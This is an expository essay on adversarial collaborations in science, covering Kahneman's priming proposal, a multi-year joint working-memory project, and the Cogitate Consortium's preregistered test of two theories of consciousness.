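The sceptics were therefore right to doubt the best-known demonstration, though wrong if they doubted that posing a smile could ever affect mood. The original question about the mechanism remains open, because people who deliberately copy a smile know they are smiling. They may draw the inference that the pen was supposed to prevent, or guess what the experimenter hopes to find. The pen may still work in some settings. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026), people with a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones.

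### The offer that priming researchers declined

Before he lost faith in behavioural priming, Kahneman defended it with an argument much like Sheldrake's. He recalled in his Edge lecture that a former student told him she doubted the study in which thoughts of old age made people walk more slowly, and wanted to repeat it. Kahneman believed the result, but he advised her not to try because she would fail. He said he would fail too, because such experiments required an artistic skill that the study's author, John Bargh, had and they lacked.

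After a workshop on the problem, Kahneman wrote to a list of priming researchers to warn them of a "looming train-wreck" that would damage their students' job prospects. He proposed a "daisy chain" of laboratories that all believed in priming. Each would choose its favourite result, and the next laboratory in the chain would try to repeat it. Since every laboratory would have the special skill needed, nobody could blame a failure on incompetent outsiders. Someone leaked the letter, *Nature* published it a week after he wrote it, and Kahneman lost many friends. Almost nobody took up the proposal.

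Kahneman concluded that the researchers believed their findings but weren't sure they could reproduce them. That is plausible, but they also had more to lose than to gain from the offer, because sceptics would have discounted a success by a chain of believers, while everyone would have noticed a failure. Including sceptics, as the Transparent Psi Project later did, would have made a success more convincing.

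### Can a field move on without them?

Kahneman thought it didn't matter that the priming researchers never conceded, because research on priming was "effectively dead" and psychology had improved. The wider reforms support him to some extent. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes new habits of training, openness and replication that did not depend on researchers changing their minds about their own failed studies. It also warns that a deeper transformation is still at an early stage.

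But a field can abandon a topic for reasons other than the evidence, such as the career worries Kahneman mentioned. After 17 laboratories failed to reproduce the pen study, a cautious student might have avoided facial feedback too, and psychologists could have given up on an effect that the Many Smiles Collaboration later found by other methods. A joint study gives outsiders a better reason to drop a topic, because the effect's proponents had a chance to choose the conditions.

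Proponents can also continue their research without the support of the rest of the field. Most academic psychologists have never accepted psi, yet parapsychologists have studied it for more than a century and have their own journals. Priming researchers depended on mainstream departments for their students' jobs, so they had much more to lose when their colleagues stopped believing them.

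## What did rival laboratories learn from several years of joint work on memory?

Most of the collaborations described so far ended after one article. The project on working memory (what people can hold in mind during a task), the earlier example of preregistration, ran from 2016 to 2020. Its three teams conducted 15 main experiments together.

The idea for the collaboration came from a poster at a meeting of the Psychonomic Society. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023), Robert Logie recalls that the poster showed people could remember digits while making spatial judgements without doing worse at either task, as long as each was within their ability. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos had a theory that predicted worse memory for the digits. They talked to Logie during a break, and the three decided to investigate together instead of continuing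 to publish conflicting results. They then invited Nelson Cowan, who had a third theory. The teams spent the first six months agreeing on a basic method.

### Three theories of working memory

Logie defends a version of the multicomponent model, which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. In this model, working memory has separate parts, including one for storing speech sounds, one for storing visual patterns, and others for reasoning. People should therefore be able to remember letters while doing arithmetic with little or no loss, unless either task exceeds the capacity of the part it relies on.

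According to Barrouillet and Camos's theory of time-based resource sharing, memories fade quickly unless people silently repeat them or turn their attention back to them. They also propose that attention can do only one thing at a time, so the letters fade while a person works on a sum.

In Cowan's embedded-processes theory, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory. Attention keeps about three to five of the active items especially accessible. Remembering letters and doing sums have to share this small capacity, so people should do worse at each when they do them together.

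### Four experiments with letters and sums

*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that the three teams ran with young adults. Participants saw or heard a random list of consonants, one per second, spent ten seconds judging whether sums such as 3 + 5 = 8 were correct, and then recalled the letters in order. They also did each task alone. A dual-task cost is the drop in accuracy when people combine two tasks.

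A list that is easy for one person may overload another, so the experimenters first measured each participant's span. They started with five letters, lengthened the list when the person got at least 80% right over two trials, and shortened it otherwise. They adjusted the number of sums in ten seconds in the same way. In the first experiment, the average span was 6.3 letters and 8 sums. Logie's camp usually adjusted difficulty this way but the other two camps usually did not, which might have explained why their earlier results conflicted.

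In some conditions participants also repeated "ba" twice a second, which makes it hard to rehearse letters silently. In experiments 3 and 4 they did this throughout, including while the experimenters measured their spans.

Each team preregistered how large it expected every effect to be. They expressed effects as fractions of the typical difference between people, and called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table compares the predicted and measured drops in performance when people did two tasks at once.

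| Experiment | Task | Multiple components | Time-based resource sharing | Embedded processes | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Letters on screen (64 people) | Letters | Small | Medium | Large | 0.73 |
| | Sums | None | Medium | Large | None |
| 2. Spoken letters (64 people) | Letters | None | Medium | Medium | 1.21 |
| | Sums | None | Medium | Medium | 0.43 |
| 3. Letters on screen, always with "ba" (32 people) | Letters | None or small | Medium | Larger than in 1 and 2 | 1.64 |
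| | Sums | None | Large | None | None |
| 4. Spoken letters, always with "ba" (32 people) | Letters | None or small | Same as in 3 | Larger than in 2 | 1.32 |
| | Sums | None or small | Some | None | 0.42 |

The multicomponent team was wrong about the letters in all four experiments but made the most accurate predictions about the sums. The other two teams rightly expected people to forget more letters, but both wrongly expected arithmetic to suffer in experiment 1. Cowan's team also wrongly predicted that saying "ba" would disrupt the sums as well, and that it would reduce the drop in performance from doing two tasks at once. Barrouillet and Camos's team correctly predicted that doing arithmetic and saying "ba" would each reduce memory by a separate amount, and that saying "ba" would reduce it more.

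The teams ran each experiment in both Edinburgh and Switzerland. If the experimenters' expectations had influenced the results, the drop in memory performance should have been smaller in Edinburgh, where Logie's team expected little or none, but in the first three experiments it was larger there.

The teams could still describe the same result differently. Arithmetic lowered letter recall by about 10 percentage points in experiment 1 and about 15 in experiment 2. Logie's team had called drops of this size small in earlier work and stressed how much people still remembered. That is a fair point about the theory, but the team's prediction still failed on the agreed scale, which it had been asked to use.

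Logie's team also pointed out that people with a long letter span did not reliably have a high arithmetic span, as one would expect if the two tasks use separate abilities. The correlations in the four experiments were 0.24, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.01. None was significant, but the samples were small. Pooling the samples gives a correlation of about 0.2 (p ≈ 0.01), so the two spans are probably weakly related.

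### Revising the theories between experiments

After the first two experiments, the multicomponent team suggested an explanation for its failed prediction. People had rehearsed silently while the experimenters measured their spans, so the lists might have been too long for the speech store alone. If so, measuring spans while people said "ba" should give shorter lists that fit the store, and the drop in performance from adding a second task should largely disappear. The lists in experiment 3 were shorter, averaging five letters, but the drop in performance was larger.

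Cowan's team revised two assumptions. It no longer assumed that silent rehearsal helps with sums, or that people divide their attention equally between the tasks. Instead, it assumed that people give the sums the attention they need and the letters what is left. If the sums always displace one letter, for example, the loss is a sixth of a six-letter list but a fifth of a five-letter list. The team therefore predicted that in experiments 3 and 4 memory would suffer more and arithmetic would not suffer. Memory did suffer more, and arithmetic did not suffer in experiment 3. Before experiment 4, the team wrote that it would have to change the theory further if arithmetic suffered again with spoken letters, which it did.

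The preregistered predictions also show errors in the collaborators' later accounts. The joint article's discussion credits Barrouillet and Camos's team with predicting the larger memory cost in experiments 3 and 4, but for experiment 3 the team had predicted a medium cost, the same as in the first two. Logie later recalled that all three teams had expected "ba" to change the size of the dual-task cost to memory, but Barrouillet and Camos's team had predicted no change.

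### Ageing

*How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment with people aged 18 to 81, who earned points for prioritizing either the letters or the sums. Cowan's team expected younger adults to be better at shifting their priorities, but people of all ages did this equally well, as the other two teams had predicted. The drop in performance from doing both tasks at once grew with age, which only Cowan's team had predicted.

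Other work from the project complicates this result. According to Logie, a meta-analysis found little or no increase with age in studies that matched difficulty to each person, as this experiment had done. Jaroslawska, Rhodes and colleagues then tested 119 younger and older adults with four versions of the second task (*What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, 2020). *Cognitive-Cognitive Dual-task in aging*, a later study by another group, reports their finding that older adults' performance on that task declined more than younger adults' across different kinds of material.

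In *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025) found that some measures decline faster than others and that dual-task costs level off in mid-life. According to the project's data record, *Working Memory Across the Adult Lifespan* (Logie, 2021), one theory had assumed a single general ability that declines with age, while the multicomponent theory had assumed several abilities that decline at different rates. The different rates of decline favour the multicomponent theory, but not decisively, because two measures that depend on one ability to different degrees could also decline at different rates.

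### What each team changed and what it kept

No team abandoned its theory. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about a third of participants in such projects reported a change of belief. Cowan and colleagues say that their own views remained "rather entrenched" but that the details shifted. In Lakatos's terms, each team kept the core of its theory and changed the auxiliary assumptions around it:

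- **Multiple components:** Logie's team still holds that memory and reasoning use separate parts. It no longer assumes that a person's measured span shows what the speech store can hold unaided. It suggested that people who can't rehearse try other memory tricks, which draw on long-term memory just as arithmetic does.
- **Time-based resource sharing:** Barrouillet and Camos's team still holds that attention alternates between remembering and working. It gave up the assumption that people share their time evenly, and suggested that they put the sums first because each sum soon leaves the screen.
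- **Embedded processes:** Cowan's team still holds that the two tasks share a limited focus of attention. It suggested that recalling a familiar sum takes over attention in a way people can't control. If so, a second task that doesn't rely on recalled facts should suffer when people also have to remember letters.

Cowan and colleagues follow Lakatos in defending such repairs. In their example, a psychologist who thinks eyewitnesses are rarely reliable can accept that witnesses do well in one more kind of police line-up than predicted and still keep the general view.

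The teams also admit a mistake in how they recorded their predictions. Each team had to predict every result, often under time pressure, and sometimes could not document which predictions followed from its theory and which were guesses. Cowan's team could therefore call one failure "relatively inconsequential" because it had derived the prediction from arbitrary numbers. That may be true, but then a correct prediction should have counted for little too. The team could have avoided the problem by stating its confidence beforehand, as the theorists in the active-inference study did.

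Some later changes came closer to the core of the theories. Logie reports that Cowan now accepts that people may store a little information outside the focus of attention. He also reports that Barrouillet and Camos have added a store for visual and spatial information. The 2018 article had said that, in their theory, such information depends entirely on attention. The experiments with letters did not test that claim, so they can't by themselves explain the change.

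Cowan and colleagues see the growing similarity of the theories as progress, since all three must now explain the same data. But theories can also become similar because researchers borrow parts from rival theories, so by Lakatos's test the new versions still have to make successful predictions.

### Different people, different strategies

Logie came to think that part of the conflict arose because psychologists average results across people who do the same task in different ways. For example, people usually find lists of long words, or of words that sound alike, harder to remember, and psychologists take this as evidence for a store of speech sounds. In an earlier study of 252 volunteers, he and his colleagues found that 43% did not reliably show all these effects. The effects depended largely on whether people said they had rehearsed the words silently.

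The collaborators had asked participants in the first experiment how they did the sums. Some had counted up to the answer, and others had remembered it. Fewer people reported counting, and more reported remembering, when they also had to hold letters in mind or say "ba". Participants in another experiment, who were asked after every trial, gave similar answers. Logie argues that this switch largely explains why arithmetic did not suffer.

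The explanation is plausible, but it relies on people's reports of their own thinking and doesn't clearly favour Logie's theory. If the two tasks used separate resources, people would have had no obvious reason to change how they did the sums. Logie could reply that counting uses the same inner speech as rehearsing letters, but his team had predicted that the sums would not need it.

Logie also suggests that the theories address different levels of explanation, with Cowan's mainly about overall capacity and the multicomponent model about the parts that produce it. Similarly, a runner's time over 100 metres measures overall fitness but doesn't show what the heart, lungs and muscles each contribute. The theories' wider aims may differ in this way, but the teams still disagreed in the joint experiments, where they made different predictions about the same scores.

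### The founders' assessment

Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, call the collaboration's results "somewhat inconclusive". They credit the work with making researchers study each other's models closely and notice what those models have in common. But they point out that an experiment has to meet many requirements before all sides will accept it, which can complicate the method. They were not surprised that no theory won, because psychologists had designed all of them to explain the same basic findings.

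They also warn that focusing on how models differ may distract researchers from questions that no model answers well. They think the most important of these is how people control their own thinking. Baddeley and Hitch attribute this control to a "central executive", while Logie wants to replace it with many processes that need no central control. Hitch and colleagues think this is premature. A collaboration between rival camps might not address the question, because this disagreement is within one camp.

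Their history of the model also raises doubts about how much the joint work brought the theories together. In 2000, long before the project began, Baddeley added a store that combines different kinds of information. He and his colleagues now identify this store with the focus of attention, and they say such extensions had already made the model look more like Cowan's.

### What repeated rounds added

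After the first two experiments, the multicomponent team could still have blamed its failure on lists that were too long for the speech store. The next two experiments tested a prediction based on that explanation, and the prediction failed. They also let Cowan's team test its revised assumptions on new data, which supported one assumption and revealed an exception to another.

Repeating experiments also showed which surprising results were reliable. Arithmetic performance fell slightly when the letters were spoken, in experiments 2 and 4, but not when they appeared on screen, in experiments 1 and 3. This pattern held up, unlike the main surprise in the Linda study, but its cause is uncertain because participants also started saying "ba" at different points in the two kinds of task.

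Adding a third theory, Barrouillet and Camos's, and a wider range of ages made it harder to treat the dispute as a contest between two fixed sides. Their predictions resembled Cowan's in the experiments with young adults but were closer to Logie's in the study of ageing.

Even 15 experiments did not produce a winner. According to Logie, no theory fully predicted the results of any of them. The project needed four years of funding and five postdoctoral researchers, who ran most of the work and, being less committed to any theory, acted as arbiters when the senior scientists could not agree. Cowan and colleagues still regret that the rules of the Linda study tended to end that collaboration after three experiments. They suggest keeping the limit of three experiments per article but planning more than one article from the start.

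## How were two theories of consciousness put to a joint test?

The main proponents of IIT and its rival, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), let outsiders run their experiment, whereas the three memory teams tested their theories in their own laboratories. The outsiders, the Cogitate Consortium, recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. Both theories made some correct predictions, but each also made at least one wrong prediction that its proponents had agreed beforehand was important.

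### Why the theories predict different brain activity

Much of what the brain does with a picture happens without the person's awareness, in specialized circuits that work side by side. According to GNWT, the picture becomes conscious when information about it enters a network that spreads it across the brain. Melloni and colleagues describe this "workspace" as neurons whose long fibres connect the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with areas further back, including those that recognize faces and objects. Only activity strong enough to cross a threshold enters the network. It does so about a quarter of a second after the picture appears and sets off a burst across the network, which supporters of the theory call ignition.

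The burst only marks an update. If a picture stays the same, the workspace has nothing new to spread, so its activity can return to normal while temporary changes in the connections between neurons preserve the content. When the picture disappears, the person has the new experience of seeing a blank screen, so there should be a second burst.

IIT starts from experience rather than the brain. Its proponents list five properties that they think every experience must have, such as unity, and infer what a physical system needs in order to have them. Above all, its parts must affect one another so that the whole has effects that the separate parts would not have. A quantity called phi measures how far this is true. A row of light sensors that do not affect one another has a phi of zero, because cutting the row in two would change nothing. According to IIT, a person's experience is identical to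 the structure of causes and effects in the part of the brain where phi is highest. Supporters expect this part to be mainly at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids. The structure should therefore last exactly as long as the experience.

If someone looks at a face for a second and a half, IIT predicts steady, face-specific activity at the back of the brain throughout. GNWT predicts two short bursts at the front, one after the face appears and one after it disappears.

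The experiment tested these claims about place and timing because phi and global broadcasting are hard to test directly. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could therefore respond to a failed prediction by changing the anatomical claims and keeping the core of the theory. The protocol had already called IIT's claim about the back of the brain an auxiliary prediction, so a failure there would have been only weak evidence against IIT's core.

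### Who designed the experiment and who ran it

In early 2018 a group met at the Allen Institute in Seattle to look for predictions on which the theories differed. Stanislas Dehaene was the proponent of GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch were the proponents of IIT. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led the project. Over the following months they worked out the experiments with the theorists, then preregistered the design, each theory's predictions, and what each possible result would mean for each theory.

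The researchers left the details of the analysis open at first. For two of the three recording methods, they used a third of the data to find the analyses that worked best, preregistered those, and applied them to the other two thirds, which they had not yet examined. They did not do this for the recordings from inside the skull, which are rare and hard to collect. This is a weakness because several of the most important results come from those recordings.

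Seven laboratories collected the data, one more than the protocol planned. At least two laboratories used each method, so that no result would depend on one team or one machine. The theorists were not entirely separated from the data. In the list of contributions on the project's website, Ferrante and colleagues name Boly as principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, one of three that recorded from inside the skull. Other researchers collected the data there, and the consortium pooled them with data from New York and Harvard, which limits any influence she could have had.

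### Pictures that nobody could miss

Participants saw one picture at a time in the centre of a screen, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false font" (an invented symbol that resembles a letter). The item shown faced forwards, left or right.

Before each block of trials, the experimenters named two targets, and participants pressed a button whenever either appeared. In some blocks the targets were a particular face and a particular object, which made all faces and objects relevant to the task and letters and false fonts irrelevant. In other blocks it was the other way round. The direction a picture faced never mattered for the task. Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* says the aim was to find out whether prefrontal activity relates to seeing itself or only to what people do with what they see. If it relates to seeing, it should occur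 for irrelevant pictures too.

Ferrante and colleagues report that participants spotted 97% of the targets and wrongly pressed the button for only about 1.5% of the other pictures. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had also been conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

Researchers usually study consciousness by comparing pictures that people notice with pictures that they miss. The consortium wanted pictures that everybody would see, so that a missing brain response couldn't be blamed on a faint image. It planned a second experiment with pictures that people sometimes overlook. Activity that appears for every picture may come from processing the picture and not from the experience of seeing it. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the activity each theory requires is necessary for consciousness. If a person plainly sees a face without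 the required activity, that counts against the theory. Finding the activity supports the theory much less, since most accounts of vision predict information about a face in the visual areas.

No single method shows both where and when activity occurs throughout the brain, so the consortium used three.

| Method | What it records | What it measures well | Main weakness | People tested | People in the main results |
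|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen | Location, to about 2 mm, across the whole brain | Too slow to follow changes within a second | 120 | 73 |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Timing, to about a thousandth of a second | Signals from one area can seem to come from another | 102 | 65 |
| Electrodes inside the skull | Electrical activity in the brain itself | Both location and timing | Covers only the places where surgeons put electrodes | 34 | 28 to 31 |

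The last two columns differ mainly because the consortium used data from a third of the MRI and MEG participants to develop the analysis. Each person took part with only one method, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. The people with electrodes were epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted the electrodes for medical reasons. The consortium used 3,512 electrodes that gave a clean signal and looked mainly at very fast activity, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which closely follows the firing of nearby neurons.

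### Where is the information about the picture?

To find out whether a brain area carries information about a picture, researchers train a computer program on recordings from that area, for instance to tell faces from objects, and then test it on new recordings. If it classifies them better than chance, researchers say they can decode the picture from that area. For faces and objects, the consortium also required a program trained on irrelevant pictures to succeed with relevant ones, and vice versa.

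GNWT predicted that decoding would work in the prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. IIT predicted that decoding would work best at the back of the brain and that adding prefrontal recordings would not improve it. A theory passed if researchers could decode, from the region it predicted, both the category of at least one pair (faces and objects, or letters and false fonts) and the orientation of at least one kind of picture. The rivals agreed that this test was critical for GNWT but not for IIT, because IIT concerns the effects that parts of the brain have on each other, not what an outside observer can read from them.

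The table shows how often the program was right. The category results for MEG were also above chance in both regions.

| What the program had to identify | Method | Chance | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes | 50% | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Face or object | Functional MRI | 50% | About 75% | About 60% |
| Direction of a face | Electrodes | 33% | About 95% | Not above chance |
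| Direction of a face | MEG | 33% | About 75% | 35% |
| Direction of a face | Functional MRI | 33% | About 45% | Not above chance |

The prefrontal cortex therefore carried information about the category of a picture, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. This supports GNWT against the view that the region only deals with decisions and button presses. But participants could also see which way a face was pointing, and the prefrontal recordings contained almost no trace of this. The electrode data were five to nine times as probable if the region held no information about this direction as if it held some. The MEG result of 35% was statistically above chance, but the signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

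A supporter of GNWT could reply that the electrodes did not record single neurons, so they could have missed a code for direction scattered finely across neurons. That is possible, though the same electrodes did pick up the category. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person sees, as GNWT holds, or only some of it, such as categories.

IIT passed both parts of its test. Adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain did not improve the decoding, and sometimes made it worse. For faces and objects, the electrode data favoured "no improvement" by about 19,000 to 1, but the MEG data by only 3 to 1. This result does not favour IIT over GNWT. GNWT predicts it too, because in that theory the prefrontal cortex passes on information that other areas already have.

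### Steady activity or two bursts?

The second test covered the time from the picture's appearance to its disappearance. IIT would pass only if some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture and carried information about it. GNWT would pass only if the prefrontal cortex responded briefly when the picture appeared and again when it vanished. Each theory's prediction had to hold for only one feature of the picture: its category, identity (which particular face or object it was) or orientation.

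The published protocol was less firm about GNWT's second burst than this criterion suggests. Melloni and colleagues write in one passage that GNWT predicts a burst when the picture disappears, if the person notices the change, and in another that there will "possibly" be one. By the final version of the preregistration, the second burst was part of the agreed test.

At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Twelve of them, mostly in the areas that first receive signals from the eyes, behaved the same way for every kind of picture. The other 13 responded more to one category, usually faces. IIT passed this test, though few electrodes recorded sustained activity. Of 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight kept responding for as long as the face was visible. Most of the rest responded briefly when it appeared.

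In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. For each of these electrodes, the data were at least three times as probable under a simpler pattern. If second bursts had been as common there as sustained responses were at the back of the brain, about 25 electrodes should have shown them. The same method found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was capable of detecting it.

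The researchers then looked for the second burst by allowing for an earlier response and by aligning all the trials to the moment the picture disappeared. A search with no limits on timing found only one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than GNWT had predicted. Two independent studies using similar methods had found comparable results. Of the predictions that failed in the experiment, the second burst therefore has the strongest evidence against it.

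To examine the information carried by groups of electrodes, the researchers also compared the patterns of activity for pairs of pictures at different moments. If two faces produce more similar patterns than a face and an object do, the brain area under those electrodes distinguishes the two categories at that time.

- **Category:** The back of the brain distinguished faces from objects for the full 1.5 seconds. The prefrontal cortex did so only briefly after the picture appeared, and not when it disappeared.
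- **Identity:** The back of the brain kept information about which object, letter or false font a person was seeing, but not about which face. The prefrontal cortex held none.
- **Orientation:** The back of the brain held weak information about the direction of a face, which faded after half a second. The prefrontal cortex held none.

The last result is awkward for IIT too, because people presumably kept seeing which way the face pointed. The program had been able to read a face's direction from the back of the brain with all three methods, so the information was there at some point. Ferrante and colleagues leave open whether and how the brain maintains it.

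MEG was supposed to independently check the timing in a larger group of healthy people, but its results fitted neither theory well. Some showed hints of the two bursts GNWT predicts, but these hints changed with the analysis settings and may have come from visual areas. The conclusions about timing therefore depend mainly on about 30 epilepsy patients.

### Which areas synchronize?

Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in waves. Two areas are synchronized if the timing between their waves stays constant, which researchers take as a sign that the areas are communicating.

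Both theories predicted that areas specialized for faces or objects would synchronize with another region, but they disagreed about which region and for how long. IIT predicted synchronization with the early visual areas, V1 and V2, for as long as the picture was visible. These areas register details such as the edges of a face, and IIT holds that these details must be causally bound together with the face as a whole. GNWT predicted brief synchronization with the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, when the workspace takes up the information. Each theory would fail the test if the synchronization it predicted did not occur.

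The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency:

PPC = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k

N is the number of trials, and θ is the gap between the two areas' waves on a given trial, expressed as an angle. If the gap is the same on every trial, every cosine is 1 and the result is 1. If the gap varies at random, positive and negative cosines cancel out and the result is close to 0. The researchers compared the results for faces and objects, since a face area should synchronize more when the person is looking at a face.

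Neither theory passed on this measure. The electrodes showed some synchronization between the specialized areas and V1 and V2, but it ended within 0.75 seconds and involved only slow waves, below 25 cycles per second. IIT had predicted lasting synchronization in the faster gamma waves, which are more closely linked to the firing of neurons. Most of the effect could also be explained more simply by both areas responding to the same picture, which makes their activity rise and fall together even if no signal passes between them. The electrodes showed no synchronization of the predicted kind between the specialized areas and the prefrontal cortex. MEG found only early, slow synchronization with both regions.

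Because this measure is sensitive to noise, the researchers also tried one they had not preregistered. It tests whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together, after subtracting the direct response to the picture. With this measure, the researchers found a link in the electrode data between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas, in gamma waves and at the time GNWT had predicted. Links with V1 and V2 appeared clearly only for objects and were brief.

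In functional MRI, the face area was more strongly connected with V1 and V2 and with part of the prefrontal cortex when people saw faces, which is consistent with both theories. The object area's connections with these regions showed no such increase. MRI is too slow to show whether a connection lasts half a second or one and a half, so it could not test the part of IIT's prediction that had failed.

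The evidence against IIT is weaker than the evidence against GNWT's second burst. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and in the second analysis the V1 and V2 results for each category came from only four patients. In the preregistered analysis, the electrode data favoured the absence of IIT's synchronization by a factor of between 1.15 and 4.9, and the lower figure is close to no evidence. The experiment did not find the synchronization IIT predicted, but it could easily have missed it. GNWT's success on the second measure also calls for caution, because the researchers chose that measure after the planned one had supported neither theory.

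### What passed and what failed

| Test | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the category | Passed | Passed |
| Decoding the orientation | Passed | Failed with electrodes and MRI; weak and doubtful success with MEG |
| Response while the picture is visible | Passed, at a small share of electrodes | Passed for the first burst |
| Response when the picture disappears | No separate prediction | Failed |
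| Information about the picture over time | Passed for category and some identities, but not for orientation | Category only, and only after the picture appeared |
| Synchronization, planned measure | Failed | Failed |
| Synchronization, measure added later | Failed, because the links were brief | Matched the prediction |

Simply counting the cells probably makes IIT look more successful than it was. Its clearest successes were in decoding, which the rivals had agreed was not critical for IIT. Many other theories also predict that the back of the brain holds information about a picture. IIT deserves more credit for sustained activity, which was a riskier prediction. Its most distinctive prediction, synchronization within the back of the brain, failed.

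Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results agree with some predictions of both theories but substantially challenge central claims of each. They consider the lack of sustained synchronization at the back of the brain the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing response when the picture disappeared the most serious problem for GNWT. A person's experience obviously changes when a picture is replaced by a blank screen, and GNWT offers no other account of how the workspace registers that change. They add that the prefrontal cortex seemed to represent only some of what people saw.

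The researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. In *Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025), Melloni says the project "isn't about crowning a winner" but about testing ideas more rigorously. The theories' defenders later interpreted the failures differently.

The consortium followed Lakatos in giving failed predictions more weight than successful ones, but its pass marks were lenient, because a theory usually needed to be right about only one feature. If a theory had needed to be right about every feature, IIT would also have failed the test of sustained activity, because information about orientation faded. The preregistration ranked the predictions by importance but gave no formula for combining them into one score. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formula that accounts for how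 central each prediction is and how reliable each measurement is.

The results also affect theories that nobody in the project was defending. Some "higher-order" theories hold that a person is conscious of a picture only if the brain also represents its own state of seeing it. In some versions, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, so the missing information about identity and orientation counts against those versions as well. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* treats this overlap as the experiment's more important lesson because it shows a problem with the measurements as well as the theories. A recording that reveals where the brain holds information about a face cannot by itself show which theory explains why the person sees it.

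## Why did the consciousness experiment not end the dispute?

The leading theorists of both camps co-authored the *Nature* article, which reported serious problems for both theories. But Ferrante and colleagues also gave each camp a section of the supplement to interpret the results, and each camp used it to argue that the most important results were the ones its own theory had predicted.

### What IIT's supporters wrote

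Boly, Koch and Tononi count two of IIT's three predictions as supported, those about decoding and lasting activity. They accept that the third, lasting synchronization with the early visual areas, failed, but they think it may well have failed because there were too few electrodes. They conclude that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary.

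Their count is generous, because both camps had agreed beforehand that decoding was not critical for IIT. Of IIT's two critical predictions, one passed and one failed. Their conclusion also goes beyond the data. Participants' prefrontal cortex was active during the experiment, so the recordings can't show what people would experience without it. The three describe a better test themselves, which is to switch off the prefrontal cortex and see whether people still see faces, as IIT predicts. But they add that some prefrontal areas may contribute part of the experience, such as an abstract or evaluative aspect of a face. With that allowance, finding information about a picture in the prefrontal cortex hardly counts against IIT.

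Their technical objections to the synchronization test are stronger. The plan had limited the analysis to electrodes that responded selectively to faces or objects and stayed active throughout. Too few electrodes qualified, so the consortium also used ones that responded only briefly, which are less likely to show a lasting link. Ferrante and colleagues say a stricter selection gave similar results. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, so neither analysis could settle much.

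The three also suggest that IIT's prediction may have been about the wrong frequency, because the electrodes did show some synchronization in slower waves. But that synchronization was brief too, and according to IIT, the firing of neurons, which the fast waves follow closely, is part of the physical basis of consciousness. IIT's proponents would therefore need a theoretical reason to switch the prediction to slower waves.

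IIT's supporters attribute the fading of information about a face's direction to small eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second. If the picture shifted slightly on the retina, different neurons would have responded to it, and the old pattern would have seemed to disappear. The consortium tracked participants' eyes, so researchers could check whether the information lasts longer in trials without such movements.

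### What Dehaene wrote

Dehaene writes that GNWT predicted some of the experiment's findings and IIT did not. He starts with the burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared. The burst lasted about a fifth of a second no matter how long the picture stayed, differed between faces and objects, and occurred even when the picture had nothing to do with the task. He also cites the brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas specialized for faces and objects.

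The link appeared only with the measure that the consortium added after the planned one failed. Prefrontal activity also differed between faces and objects slightly earlier than the agreed window, at about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared instead of 0.3 to 0.5. Dehaene treats the earlier timing as settling an old question about when ignition begins.

Dehaene admits that the missing second burst is a challenge, but suggests that participants did not consciously notice the picture disappear. The patients with electrodes sat through 720 trials, about half an hour of pictures, and the moment of disappearance was never useful to them. They may have become aware of each picture and then thought about something else before it vanished. He also doubts that they were ever aware of which way a face pointed. He proposes making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having the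 object slide behind a screen.

The protocol by Melloni and colleagues had allowed for this explanation, but the final criterion did not. If participants had noticed the blank screen on a fair number of trials, the average should still have shown a weaker second burst. The consortium didn't find one, although its tests could have missed a very weak burst.

If Dehaene is right about wandering attention, IIT also loses its most impressive success. IIT predicts that activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the experience. If people stopped experiencing the picture halfway through, that activity outlasted the experience and can't be what the experience consists of. Both camps therefore need to know how long people experienced each picture, but the experimenters assumed the answer without asking participants. Dehaene suggests a new experiment in which participants report how long the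 experience lasted.

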